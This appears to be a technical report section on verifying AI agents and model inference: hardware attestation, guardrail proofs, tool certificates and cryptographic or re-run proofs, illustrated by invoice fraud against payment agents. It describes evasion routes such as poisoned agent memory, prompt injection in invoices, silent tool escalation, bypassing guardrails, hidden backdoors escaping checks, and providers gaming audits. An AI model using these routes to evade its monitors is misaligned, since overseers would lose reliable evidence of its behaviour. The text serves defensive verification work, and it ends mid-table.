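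These distinctions explain how OWASP can recommend cryptographic identity for agents while saying that attestation for LLMs does not exist. In Playbook 4 of its threats guide, OWASP asks operators to verify agents' identities cryptographically and to have agents authenticate one another. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications recommends "cryptographic identity attestation", according to SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*. Both recommendations concern the sender, and operators can follow them with ordinary digital signatures. A signature shows only that someone used the agent's key. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and impersonates the agent until someone revokes the token.

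OWASP does not define what attesting an LLM would mean. Its statement is too broad if attestation means evidence of which weights a machine loaded, because a company that runs an open-weight model on suitable hardware can already produce that evidence. If OWASP instead means evidence that an agent stayed within its authority, the statement is right, except for limits that a simple program can check.

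### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so the machine's administrator should not be able to read it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) distinguishes two main kinds. Intel's older SGX protects a single application, which developers had to write specifically for it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so existing software can run in it largely unchanged.

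Suppose the approver runs in such a virtual machine and the payer's harness wants to verify it:

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each component and adds the result to a running value: m<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(m<sub>i−1</sub>, hash of component i). The final value, *m*, depends on every measured component and on their order.
2. **Challenge.** The payer's harness sends a random number that it has never used before. Without it, an intruder could send an old report from a time when the machine was clean.
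3. **Signature.** The processor puts *m*, the random number and its firmware version into a report and signs it. Certificates link the signing key to the company that made the chip.
4. **Comparison.** The harness checks the certificates, the signature and the random number, and compares *m* with the value it expects. If anything is wrong, it refuses the instruction.

The expected value must not come from the machine under test. The company can compute it by building the approver's software itself. To verify someone else's software, it needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Without these, a matching *m* shows that the software has not changed but does not show what it does.

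The report can also cover a particular answer. If *x* is the input and *r* the response, the attested program adds this value to the report:

d = Hash(x, r)

The verifier knows from *m* which program ran, and can check in the program's source code that it computes *d* correctly. Changing the response afterwards would produce a different hash.

In *confidential processing* (2026), jer and extro describe how a journal app uses attestation as an ordinary customer. Some users' computers are too weak to run the app's language model, so the app can send work to a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud. It first checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine booted, and separate evidence from the NVIDIA GPU. It also rejects firmware below a minimum version, and it sends nothing if any check fails. The expected values are part of the open-source app on the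 user's device, so the operator cannot change them without publishing a new release.

#### What the measurement leaves out

An attacker can avoid detection by changing something that *m* does not cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that auditors found several vulnerabilities in WhatsApp's system before launch, and that Meta has fixed them all. The auditors concluded that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability. Gloria Z says developers may forget to measure settings such as feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments.

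The measurement *m* also describes how the machine started, which may differ from how it is running a week later. An intruder who takes over the operating system could replace a program without changing *m*.

This is harder for agents because much of what determines their behaviour arrives after they start. An approver whose memory contains a false entry that one supplier needs no checks could have the same *m* as an approver without that entry. The company can measure the standing instructions, which seldom change. But memory may change with every invoice, so there is no fixed value to compare it with.

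### What the hardware and AI services offer in 2026

Large models run on GPUs, so the protected area has to include the GPU as well as the main processor. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises this protection on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, with near-native performance and no changes to the customer's code. Each GPU has its own identity key and produces its own report, which software in the protected virtual machine can fetch and attach to the processor's report. The two chips encrypt the data passing between them.

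The largest models need many GPUs. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first system to offer this protection across a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Attesting so many devices as a single trusted system is still a challenge, according to the summary of an NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference. If each of the 108 processors produces acceptable evidence 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the whole rack passes only about 90% of the time (0.999<sup>108</sup>), and the operator has to decide what to do when it fails.

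Several large AI services use this kind of hardware:

- **Apple** runs Private Cloud Compute for requests that are too demanding for its devices. In 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).
- **WhatsApp** uses protected machines for tasks such as summarising unread messages, as Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes.
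- **Google** has a similar service, Private AI Compute. eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* mentions favourable independent audits but also the objection that Google still controls the infrastructure.
- **Cohere**, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault in September 2026. It plans to publish the software that serves its models so that auditors can check it for leaks, according to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.
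- **OpenAI** began a closed test of Private Inference in November 2026. Only a small group of companies can use it, and OpenAI has given no date for a wider launch.

The companies present these services mainly as a way to keep customers' data private. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) dispute that claim in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, arguing that AI features still conflict with secure messaging. Integrity, meaning evidence of which software handled a request, is more useful for detecting rogue agents. Privacy and integrity are related, because a customer who cannot tell what software is running cannot know whether it leaks data.

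Privacy can also hinder monitoring, since a provider that cannot read its customers' prompts cannot look for misuse in them. OpenAI addresses this with a companion service that checks requests for signs of misuse without OpenAI storing the customers' data. Gloria Z suggests building safety classifiers and audit logs into the attested software. An auditor could then verify that the checks are in place without reading anyone's conversations.

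### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system of this kind for people who use somebody else's agent. The developer may claim to run a guardrail (a check on the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls) but skip it to save money. Users cannot inspect the agent to find out, because the developer wants to keep its instructions secret.

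In one design, an open-source program containing the guardrail starts inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware records a measurement (a hash) of the program's code. The developer then loads the private agent into the same program, which passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each response, the program obtains a signed report containing the measurement and a hash of the input and response. The user can then check, without seeing the agent's instructions, that the stated guardrail ran.

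Jin and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with agents built on GPT-5.1 and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They altered the guardrail's code in ten trials, the signed report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

Latency increased by 34% on average. The table shows the time for one response, which is the sum of the mean times for the guardrail, the response and the signed report.

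| Guardrail | Without a TEE | With a TEE and report | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, for unsafe content | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | 41% |
| Loki, for false statements | 17.9 s | 22.9 s | 28% |

Most of the extra time came from encryption and from routing network traffic out of the protected area. Producing the report took about 0.1 seconds and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost $0.19 an hour, compared with $0.01 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. This is 18.5 times as much, but a company that pays suppliers could easily afford the total of roughly $140 a month.

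Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, so a user could receive a valid proof along with a harmful answer. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and look for wording that gets past it. If the agent can run commands inside the protected area, it might bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, they suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, which cannot execute anything.

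The experiment also used outside services for every model call, including the calls to Llama Guard. The proof therefore shows that the program sent the text to the service and used the reply, but not which weights produced that reply.

A fixed rule avoids several of these problems. The payments company could put the account rule into the attested program, and the bank could refuse any transfer without a valid report that the rule had run. Persuasive text in an invoice has no effect on a comparison of two account numbers, and an extra 0.1 seconds hardly matters for a bank transfer. The report would be evidence of authority, but only for the part the rule covers.

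The bank would also need to know which supplier file the rule used, so the report should include a hash of that file. But a valid report would not rule out that a fraudster had already changed the file.

### Certificates for an agent's tools

An agent's authority also depends on its tools, which may change after it receives its credentials. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation. In Zhou's example, an agent with permission to write and test code acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials remain valid. A TEE might not detect this either, because the agent can connect to new tools without any change to its program.

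Zhou's remedy is a certificate that includes a hash of the agent's tool list:

H = SHA-256(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool)

Before granting access, a verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current list. If the result differs from the certified hash, the verifier denies access until a person or organisation has authorised the change. If the invoice reader gained the bank transfer tool, its hash would no longer match and the bank could refuse it access. New conversations and memories do not affect the hash, so ordinary work does not invalidate the certificate.

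The verifier also checks who issued the certificate, whether the agent's limits allow the request, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. An agent may issue certificates to agents below it, but those certificates must set limits at least as strict as its own and allow fewer further levels of delegation. A compromised invoice reader therefore could not create a second approver.

The basic check took 97 microseconds. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, Zhou reports that the whole framework added less than 0.02% to the running time and detected seven attack scenarios in real time with no false positives. The scenarios came from the paper's own list of threats, so the tests show that the mechanism works as designed but provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. For prompt injection, the framework mainly provides a tamper-evident record that helps investigators find where the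 malicious text entered.

For closed-source tools, the certificate's hash covers only the public description, including the name, version and format of calls, so a supplier could change the tool's code without changing the hash. The certificate also names the agent's model and version, but this is not evidence that those weights are running. The verifier needs a truthful list of current tools as well, and a compromised machine could send the old list. The payments company should therefore have the gateway that handles tool calls, rather than the agent, compile the list.

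The five payments of €8,000 would pass unnoticed, because the compromised approver used only the tools it was supposed to have.

### AttestLLM and models on devices

A hash of the weights is simple evidence of which model a machine loaded, but it has to be computed where the attacker cannot reach. Phones and similar devices may have only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory, far too little for a language model. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) works within this limit by checking a few layers at a time.

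Before the device leaves the factory, the maker slightly adjusts the model's weights so that each layer produces a secret pattern, or watermark, when it receives certain stored inputs. While the model is in use, a timer in the TEE regularly requests a random selection of layers. The TEE runs the stored inputs through them and looks for the watermark. If any part of the watermark is missing, the device resets.

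If an attacker has altered *t* of the model's *L* layers and each round checks *k* of them, the chance of escaping detection for *r* rounds is:

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]<sup>r</sup>

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The formula assumes that the watermark check always fails on an altered layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each round checks four of them. The first round catches an attacker who replaces the whole model. With four altered layers, the chance of escaping ten rounds is about 0.4%. With one altered layer, the chance is still 26%, and it falls below 1% only after 35 rounds. At one round per 200 tokens, 35 rounds take 7,000 tokens of output.

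A small change to the weights, such as a backdoor, might also leave the watermark intact. Zhang and colleagues therefore monitor the memory that holds the weights and block the model if anything there changes while it runs.

In tests on models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, the method reportedly added 62 times less delay and 30 times less energy use than the best earlier method. It was designed to stop resellers from running unauthorised models on a manufacturer's hardware. It assumes that the device's operating system is trustworthy, so it does not cover an attacker who has taken control of the operating system. The method would suit a payments company that scans invoices on its own handheld devices, but not one that rents its models from a provider.

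### Obstacles to wider use

#### Closed models

A company that rents a model can protect and attest only its own side of the connection. It can prove that its harness contacted the provider's genuine service, but not what happened there. Proving that would require the provider to attest its own servers and publish the expected values.

Publishing a hash of the weights would not reveal the weights. The software around them is a harder problem, because outsiders cannot assess it from a hash. Cohere's plan to publish its serving software would help. Even a hash that outsiders cannot interpret could help a customer notice that the model had changed while its version name stayed the same, and recalibrate its monitors.

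#### Trust in hardware makers

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA control the keys used to authenticate their chips' reports. Anyone who obtained the power to certify new keys could sign a report for software that had never run. Jin and colleagues likewise trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect its keys. Gloria Z considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of the technology to accept. With open chip designs such as OpenTitan, outsiders can inspect how a chip should work, but they must still trust the factory and the keys.

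How much this matters depends on the attacker. An invoice fraudster is unlikely to have a chip maker's keys, and the payments company already relies on the same makers for its ordinary computers. Gloria Z is more concerned with treaties between states, where a government might pressure a manufacturer.

#### Attacks on the protected area

Researchers have published many attacks on TEEs. Some require physical access to the machine. Others are side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory use. If an attacker extracts the key that signs reports, neither the reports nor the TEE's privacy protection can be trusted.

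Hardware makers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware, and locked cages and cameras make physical attacks harder. Both give a cloud customer some protection. But when a supplier runs an agent on its own premises and sends the payments company a report, the supplier has unlimited physical access to the machine that signed it.

#### Frequent updates

Every legitimate change to a measured component produces a new expected value. If each of the four agents has five measured components, and each component changes once a month, someone must approve 20 new values a month, or about one per working day. Reviewers may start to approve them without looking, as they do with other routine requests. Gloria Z warns that this sort of friction can lead companies to neglect updates or replace real checks with empty ones.

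Old values also have to expire, because after a chip maker fixes a security flaw in its firmware, machines running the earlier version can still produce correctly signed reports. The verifier has to know about the flaw and reject those reports, as the journal app does by requiring a minimum version.

#### Agents from different organisations

If a supplier's agent negotiated directly with the approver, the approver would need the expected values for the supplier's software, but the supplier may not want to reveal which tools and models it uses. Zhou proposes a signature that lets an agent prove certain facts about its certificate while hiding the rest. The enhanced version of the framework includes these signatures and takes 13.8 milliseconds per check.

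A valid report also covers only one deployment. The supplier could run a second, unmonitored agent on the same machine, and neither protected area would contain evidence of the other. The approver must therefore tie each connection to the report it has checked, so a different agent cannot take over the conversation.

Zhou also argues that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks verification for every agent after it. If the supplier's agent provides no evidence, attesting the approver and the payer would prove only that they ran the right software when they handled its message. The approver should treat a new account number from that agent like one in an emailed invoice.

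## Proving or re-running a model's computation

The reliability of evidence from trusted hardware depends on keys that chip makers control. Verifiable inference lets a client check that a stated model produced a given output from a given input, whatever machine the server uses. The server can attach a mathematical proof to its answer, or someone who has the weights can run the model again and compare the results. Either way, the payments company would learn which model wrote the approver's instruction to the payer, but not whether the approver had the authority to give it.

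### Committing to a model in advance

A client can check an answer only against a model that the provider has fixed beforehand. The provider fixes the model by publishing a commitment, which is a short value computed from the weights. In practice, no other weights will produce the same value. A plain hash would work, but a client would need all the weights to check a single layer against it.

A Merkle tree avoids this problem. Suppose a model has eight layers. The provider hashes each layer, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, leaving four hashes, then two, then one. The last hash, called the root, is the commitment. To prove that a given layer is layer 5 of the committed model, the provider sends that layer and three hashes, which cover layer 6, layers 7–8 and layers 1–4. The client recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published root. In a tree with a billion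 entries, proving that one entry belongs takes about 30 hashes.

A server can commit to the intermediate results of a run in the same way, so that it can't alter them after learning which ones the client will inspect. However, a server can also commit to invented numbers. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (*TensorCommitments*, 2026) warn that checking a commitment does not establish where the committed values came from. The client also needs a way to test whether the values are right.

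### Checking a product without recomputing it

Language models spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices. Suppose a client asks a server to multiply A by B, and the server returns C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

To check C, the client chooses a vector r, here (1, −1), and calculates:

- Br = (5 − 6, 7 − 8) = (−1, −1)
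- A(Br) = (−1 − 2, −3 − 4) = (−3, −7)
- Cr = (19 − 22, 43 − 50) = (−3, −7)

The last two results agree, as they must if C = AB. If the server had returned 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (−3, −8) and the client would know that C was wrong.

A server that knows r in advance can cheat. For example, it could raise both numbers in the top row of C by 1, to 20 and 23, and Cr would still be (−3, −7). The client must therefore choose r at random after the server has committed to C.

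If the client does the arithmetic modulo a prime *p* and draws each entry of r at random from the *p* possible values, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. To pass, the errors in each wrong row, multiplied by the matching entries of r, must add up to zero. Take an entry of r that multiplies a nonzero error. Once the other entries are fixed, only one of its *p* possible values makes the sum zero.

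This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes 3*n*² multiplications, while multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³. For *n* = 8,192, that is about 200 million compared with 550 billion.

*Maverick* (2026) presents a system that uses this kind of check while a model runs. The client has the server multiply the model's weight matrices by vectors, then checks the results against random combinations of the matrices' rows, which the client prepared beforehand. The server does only the ordinary computation. But the client has to take part throughout the run and needs its own copy of the weights, which rules out closed models. The method would suit a company that can store an open-weight model but lacks the hardware to run it quickly. In tests with Llama 4, the client's memory use peaked at 7 GB.

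### Proving a whole run

A client without the weights needs a proof that covers every step of the run. Proof systems differ in detail, but a typical one works as follows:

1. **Commit to the weights.** The provider publishes one commitment per model.
2. **Commit to the run.** For each request, the server runs the model and commits to the intermediate results.
3. **Draw random numbers.** The server computes them by hashing the commitments, so it doesn't have to wait for a client. If it changes a commitment, the random numbers change too.
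4. **Work backwards.** Starting from the output, the server shows that each layer's results follow from those of the layer before, until it reaches the prompt.
5. **Open the commitments.** The server reveals the committed values at the few random points that the remaining checks need.

Step 4 often uses sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about one random point. Each round halves the number of terms still in question, so a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

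A proof system is sound if false claims almost never pass. It is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A provider of a closed model needs both properties. Without zero-knowledge, its customers could use the proofs to reconstruct the weights.

### Why rounding, softmax and size make proofs expensive

Models normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the result of each operation is rounded. The final result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order on a GPU depends on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together. A small difference in the result can change one token, which can then change all the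 tokens after it.

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an integer-only version with a fixed rule for every rounding step. A server has to use this version to answer its customers, or the proof will cover a different computation from the one that produced the answer.

Softmax, which turns a model's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, is also difficult to prove because it uses exponentials and a division. Proof systems work mainly with addition and multiplication, so the server looks up the exponentials in a table and must prove that each lookup is correct.

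The arithmetic also wraps around at a prime, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 equals 2, so a dishonest server could report 2 when the correct answer is 9 and still pass the check. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a single sum inside a model can reach half of that. The system must therefore prove, for every step, that the numbers stay too small to wrap around.

The work of proving a computation grows with the size of the model and the length of the text. For 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters, Sable's server has to commit to about 600 billion numbers and prove 700 billion table lookups. The data for this doesn't fit in memory, so the server works through the model one layer at a time and computes many values twice.

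### Full proofs from 2024 to 2026

zkLLM, a system from 2024, could prove one inference by a model of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If a 2,000-token answer needed a separate proof for each token, the proofs would take about three weeks, according to an estimate by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*.

Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team developed FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures for one H100 GPU:

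- **Preparation:** 39 minutes to commit to the weights, enough for about 16 million requests.
- **Proving:** 110 tokens per second.
- **Proof size:** 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens.
- **Checking:** 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU.
- **Overhead:** 72 to 94 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs for the same text.

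An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Anthropic figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The 110 tokens per second include prompt tokens, and FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. *Maverick* cites 58.8 seconds for a single request. By default, each proof covers only one new token, the one the model ranks highest after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. The payments company would need that setting, because an altered account number could be anywhere in the approver's message.

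Solberg's Sable covers a complete reply, including random sampling and the point at which the model stops. On one GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, about 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software takes to compute them. He puts the cost at 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The chance that a false claim passes is about 1 in 2<sup>103</sup>.

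FlashProve and Sable suit different clients. FlashProve is zero-knowledge and hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might still leak information about the weights. Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and he recommends Sable for auditors of open-weight models.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies full proofs to agents, which may call their model dozens of times for one task. The system produces a single proof for the whole transcript. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

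#### Integer models and ordinary answers

The integer versions behave differently from the models that companies use today. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the ordinary model in 86.3% of positions. Two models can choose different tokens and still both be correct, because they can word the same answer differently. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

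The differences matter more for an honest provider that serves the ordinary model and wants to prove its answers later. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's integer model and found that none matched the integer model's top choice at every token. This is unsurprising given FlashProve's own tests, for which Solberg cites differences at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Even at the lower rate, a 50-token reply would match throughout only about 3% of the time if the differences were independent.

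### Proofs that check only a sample of the run

Other systems save time by checking only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to every activation in a run. The client picks a random value in the output and checks that it follows from the values in the previous layer and the committed weights. It then picks one of those earlier values and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt.

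Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated values. But when they compared two different models, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably have passed. Checking a path from output to input always includes the late layers.

The method takes milliseconds, and in the tests it always distinguished two models that behaved very differently. The researchers also tried to forge the intermediate results, for example by adjusting them step by step until they looked consistent, and the check caught these attempts. They conjecture that forgery is hard but have not proved it. Their formal guarantee covers only models whose behaviour differs substantially from the correct model's, so it would not cover a payer with a backdoor that almost never triggers. The opened values also reveal information about the model.

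TensorCommitments reduces the work further by checking the layers that matter most for the output. Baser and colleagues report that on LLaMA2 it added 0.97% of the model's run time on the server and 0.12% on the client. The client needs no GPU, but it has to trust whoever ran the one-time setup, who could use its secret numbers to forge proofs. The chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which layers the client checks.

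#### FlashProve-Next

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to solve the problem of integer models by having the provider run its ordinary floating-point model and commit to the results. The system then checks a random sample of steps, allowing a small rounding error in each. Each check starts from the committed inputs of that step, so rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer.

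If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is:

(1 − σ)<sup>k</sup>

With σ = 0.5 and *k* = 105, the chance that the samples all miss the bad parts is 1 in 2<sup>105</sup>. It has to be this small because the server draws the samples itself by hashing its commitments, so it can change a commitment slightly and try again until the samples miss the bad parts. Even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, its chance of success would be below 1 in 2<sup>40</sup>. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in total.

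The trade-off is a large tolerance. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and the proof would still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work.

Song designed the thresholds to catch providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model, a substitution that makes nearly every step wrong. He explicitly treats small changes to the output as out of scope. If an intruder changed the account number in a 200-token payment instruction, perhaps 15 tokens (7.5%) would be wrong, which is within even the stricter tolerance.

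The evidence for FlashProve-Next is also weaker than its abstract suggests. The most complete proof was for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and took 450 seconds. It used only 153 samples because the version tested gets its random numbers from an outside source, which gives the server fewer chances to retry. Song has yet to show that this version hides the provider's secrets. The tests on larger models used fewer samples or exposed some of the weights.

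#### How the systems compare

| | TensorCommitments | Anchuri and colleagues | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published (2026) | February | March | November | November | November |
| Model tested | LLaMA2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Time to prove | 0.97% of the model run | Milliseconds | 59 s for 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 450 s |
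| Proof size | Short | Somewhat larger than a full proof | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Main assumption | Honest setup | Intermediate results are hard to forge | Provider serves the integer model | Provider serves the integer model | GPU rounding errors stay within stated limits |
| What a valid proof shows | The checked layers are probably right | The server did not use a very different model | The next token is exactly right | The whole reply is exactly right | Less than half of the work and tokens are wrong |
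| Status | Open code | Accepted at a peer-reviewed conference, IEEE SaTML | Open code, not maintained | Open code | Open code, one independent developer |

Each system's results come from its own developers, and outsiders have had little time to reproduce the three from November. All five are research systems. Their times can't be used to rank them because they come from different hardware and text lengths.

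FlashProve's protocol has been verified as sound and zero-knowledge in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A slow verifier, also written in Lean, agreed with the fast one on every test proof. These checks give some extra assurance, but the fast verifier could still contain errors, and somebody still has to check that the statements in Lean describe the real system.

### Running the model again

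An auditor who has the model's weights can skip the proof and repeat the computation. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model has to produce tokens one at a time, while the auditor already has all of them and can process them in parallel.

TOPLOC lets the auditor compare activations approximately, because rounding differences between GPUs would change their hashes. In a typical setting, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. The server stores the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which serves as a fingerprint. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, with 2 bytes for each of the 128 coefficients and 2 more for a number needed to decode them. The fingerprints for a 2,000-token answer take about 16 KB.

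The auditor recomputes the same values and compares them. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which contains its digits. The auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mean or median difference between the mantissas is too large.

In a peer-reviewed ICML paper, Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision they tried and raised no false alarms, even when the server and the auditor used different GPUs. However, a small change to the weights, such as a well-hidden backdoor, might stay below the detection thresholds.

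The fingerprint also does not prove that the model generated the text. A server could write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the right model over the finished text to get a matching fingerprint. An intruder could change an account number in the answer and run the right model over the altered text in the same way. To catch this, the auditor should also check how likely the right model was to produce each token. The digits of a fraudster's account number would be very unlikely if they appeared nowhere in the prompt, but not if the approver had read them in a fraudulent invoice.

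Re-running works well for an open-weight model. If the payments company rents a server to run its vendor checker, it can store the fingerprints and regenerate some of the answers on its own machine. It cannot do this for a closed model, because only the provider has the weights.

### Auditing an API from its text

A company that receives only text can still look for statistical signs of a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) show that this reveals little when the substitute is similar. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of quantised versions, which store the weights with less precision and cost less to run. The classifiers were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling apart unrelated models and 80%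 accurate at telling apart larger and smaller models from one family.

Asking the model for its name did not help either. The models' answers usually gave the right family but did not reliably give the size or precision. A hidden instruction telling the model to claim to be Llama often misled the auditor.

A statistical test that compares many answers with those of a trusted copy was also weak. For the smaller of two models, it detected a complete switch to the quantised version less than 20% of the time. A provider can make detection harder by using the substitute model for only some answers, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the right model.

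Token probabilities would give an auditor more information, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not return any.

Text comparisons work better when the models are clearly different. Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, asked three models the same 20 factual questions 25 times each. On average, the answers of two different models were at least 25 times as far apart as repeated answers from one model. Some of the researchers work for the Gaia Foundation, whose network would use this method to find servers running the wrong model. The method assumes that most servers are honest. The researchers did not test quantised versions of the models or servers that try to evade detection.

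For the payments company, such a test might show that a provider had replaced the approver's model with a much weaker one. It would probably not find a backdoor, because a model with a dormant backdoor should resemble the original at least as closely as a quantised copy does.

### Auditing one answer in a hundred

Full proofs and re-runs are more reliable than text comparisons, but an auditor can reduce their cost by checking only some answers. If the auditor picks each answer with a probability of 1% and the server has substituted 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

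1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

This assumes that the check detects every substituted answer and that the server cannot predict which answers the auditor will pick. The server therefore has to commit to each answer before the auditor chooses.

At FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times, fully proving even 1% of answers would add 72–94% to the GPU time. To keep the extra time below 1%, the auditor could check only about one answer in 10,000. The provider would then have to substitute 30,000 answers before the auditor had the same 95% chance of catching at least one. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) use random audits to detect providers that swap models or overcharge for tokens, and report that their system reduces throughput by less than 1%.

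Random audits work against a provider that cheats to save money, because it saves little unless it cheats often. But a fraudster may need only one false payment instruction, and a 1% audit would miss it 99% of the time. The payments company should therefore check every instruction to the payer and only a sample of the other messages. At Sable's 6.4 cents per proof, checking 10,000 instructions would cost $640, which is reasonable for a company that pays €8,000 invoices. Each transfer would wait about two minutes for its proof and the check.

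### Whether OWASP's statement still holds

zkLLM produced proofs for models with 13 billion parameters in 2024, so OWASP's claim in December 2025 that cryptographic attestation for LLMs did not exist was already too broad as a statement about research. That statement is now plainly wrong, because FlashProve and Sable give cryptographic evidence that committed weights produced a particular output.

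However, the people who operate agents, for whom OWASP was writing, can buy or switch on very little of this. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. The prototype handles only 1,024 tokens, too few for a long invoice with the approver's instructions. It also requires a particular type of model and does not support random sampling.

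Some companies are trying to sell proofs of a model's computation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and claims to have made these proofs practical. Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and limits requests to 16,000 tokens. According to Infobae, it reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not published its code, so outsiders cannot verify the speed.

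Lagrange reports that it has integrated its proof system, DeepProve, into software from the defence company Anduril. The resulting prototype proves calculations such as an object's distance and movement. These calculations are much smaller than a language model's, so the project is weak evidence that an operator could use DeepProve to prove an agent's computation.

What an operator can do in late 2026 depends mainly on who has the weights:

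| Situation | What the operator can use |
|---|---|
| It runs an open-weight model on its own machines | Hardware attestation; re-runs on a second machine |
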